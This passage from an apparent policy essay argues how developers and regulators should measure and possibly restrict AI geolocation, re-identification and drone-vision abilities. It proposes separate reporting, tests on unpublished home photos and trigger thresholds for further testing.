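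This approach works better for some kinds of perception than others. Re-identification always needs a collection of images to search. But a vision-language model stores its knowledge of places in its parameters, so there is no separate database of streets to restrict, and a drone that tracks a marked vehicle needs only its camera. The governments that pose the greatest threat to their own citizens are also unlikely to restrict their own data. Even the EU, which has some of the strictest rules in the world, exempted national security from the AI Act.

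There is a case for giving perception no special treatment in safety frameworks and laws. Investigators use geolocation to establish where an atrocity took place. Rescuers could use it to find a flooded street from a picture posted without an address, and a blind person can ask a phone which station entrance is ahead. These users need precise answers, often quickly, and a cautious model would fail them while doing little to stop a government with its own computers. Laws against stalking and unlawful surveillance already punish the harmful conduct, and there is still little direct evidence of how often AI geolocation leads to attacks. However, the benefits are a strong argument only against restricting the ability, not against measuring it, and without special treatment the public depends on whichever tests companies and researchers happen to run.

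On present evidence, the best choice for AI developers is to combine early-warning measures with controls on data for face recognition and re-identification, and with filters on weapons software while closed models stay ahead of open-weight ones. Developers should report geolocation, account linking and drone vision separately, because these abilities improve at different rates and a single perception score would not be enough. They should test with unpublished photos that include ordinary homes, and test the best open-weight model alongside their own.

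Developers should also say in advance what results would lead them to test a model further or restrict it. A sharp rise in the share of home photos that a model locates to within 100 metres could trigger a trial with human participants. If beginners using the restricted model found many more homes than beginners using the best open-weight one, the developer would have grounds for limiting precise answers. If the two groups did about equally well, restricting the model would inconvenience legitimate users and protect almost nobody.
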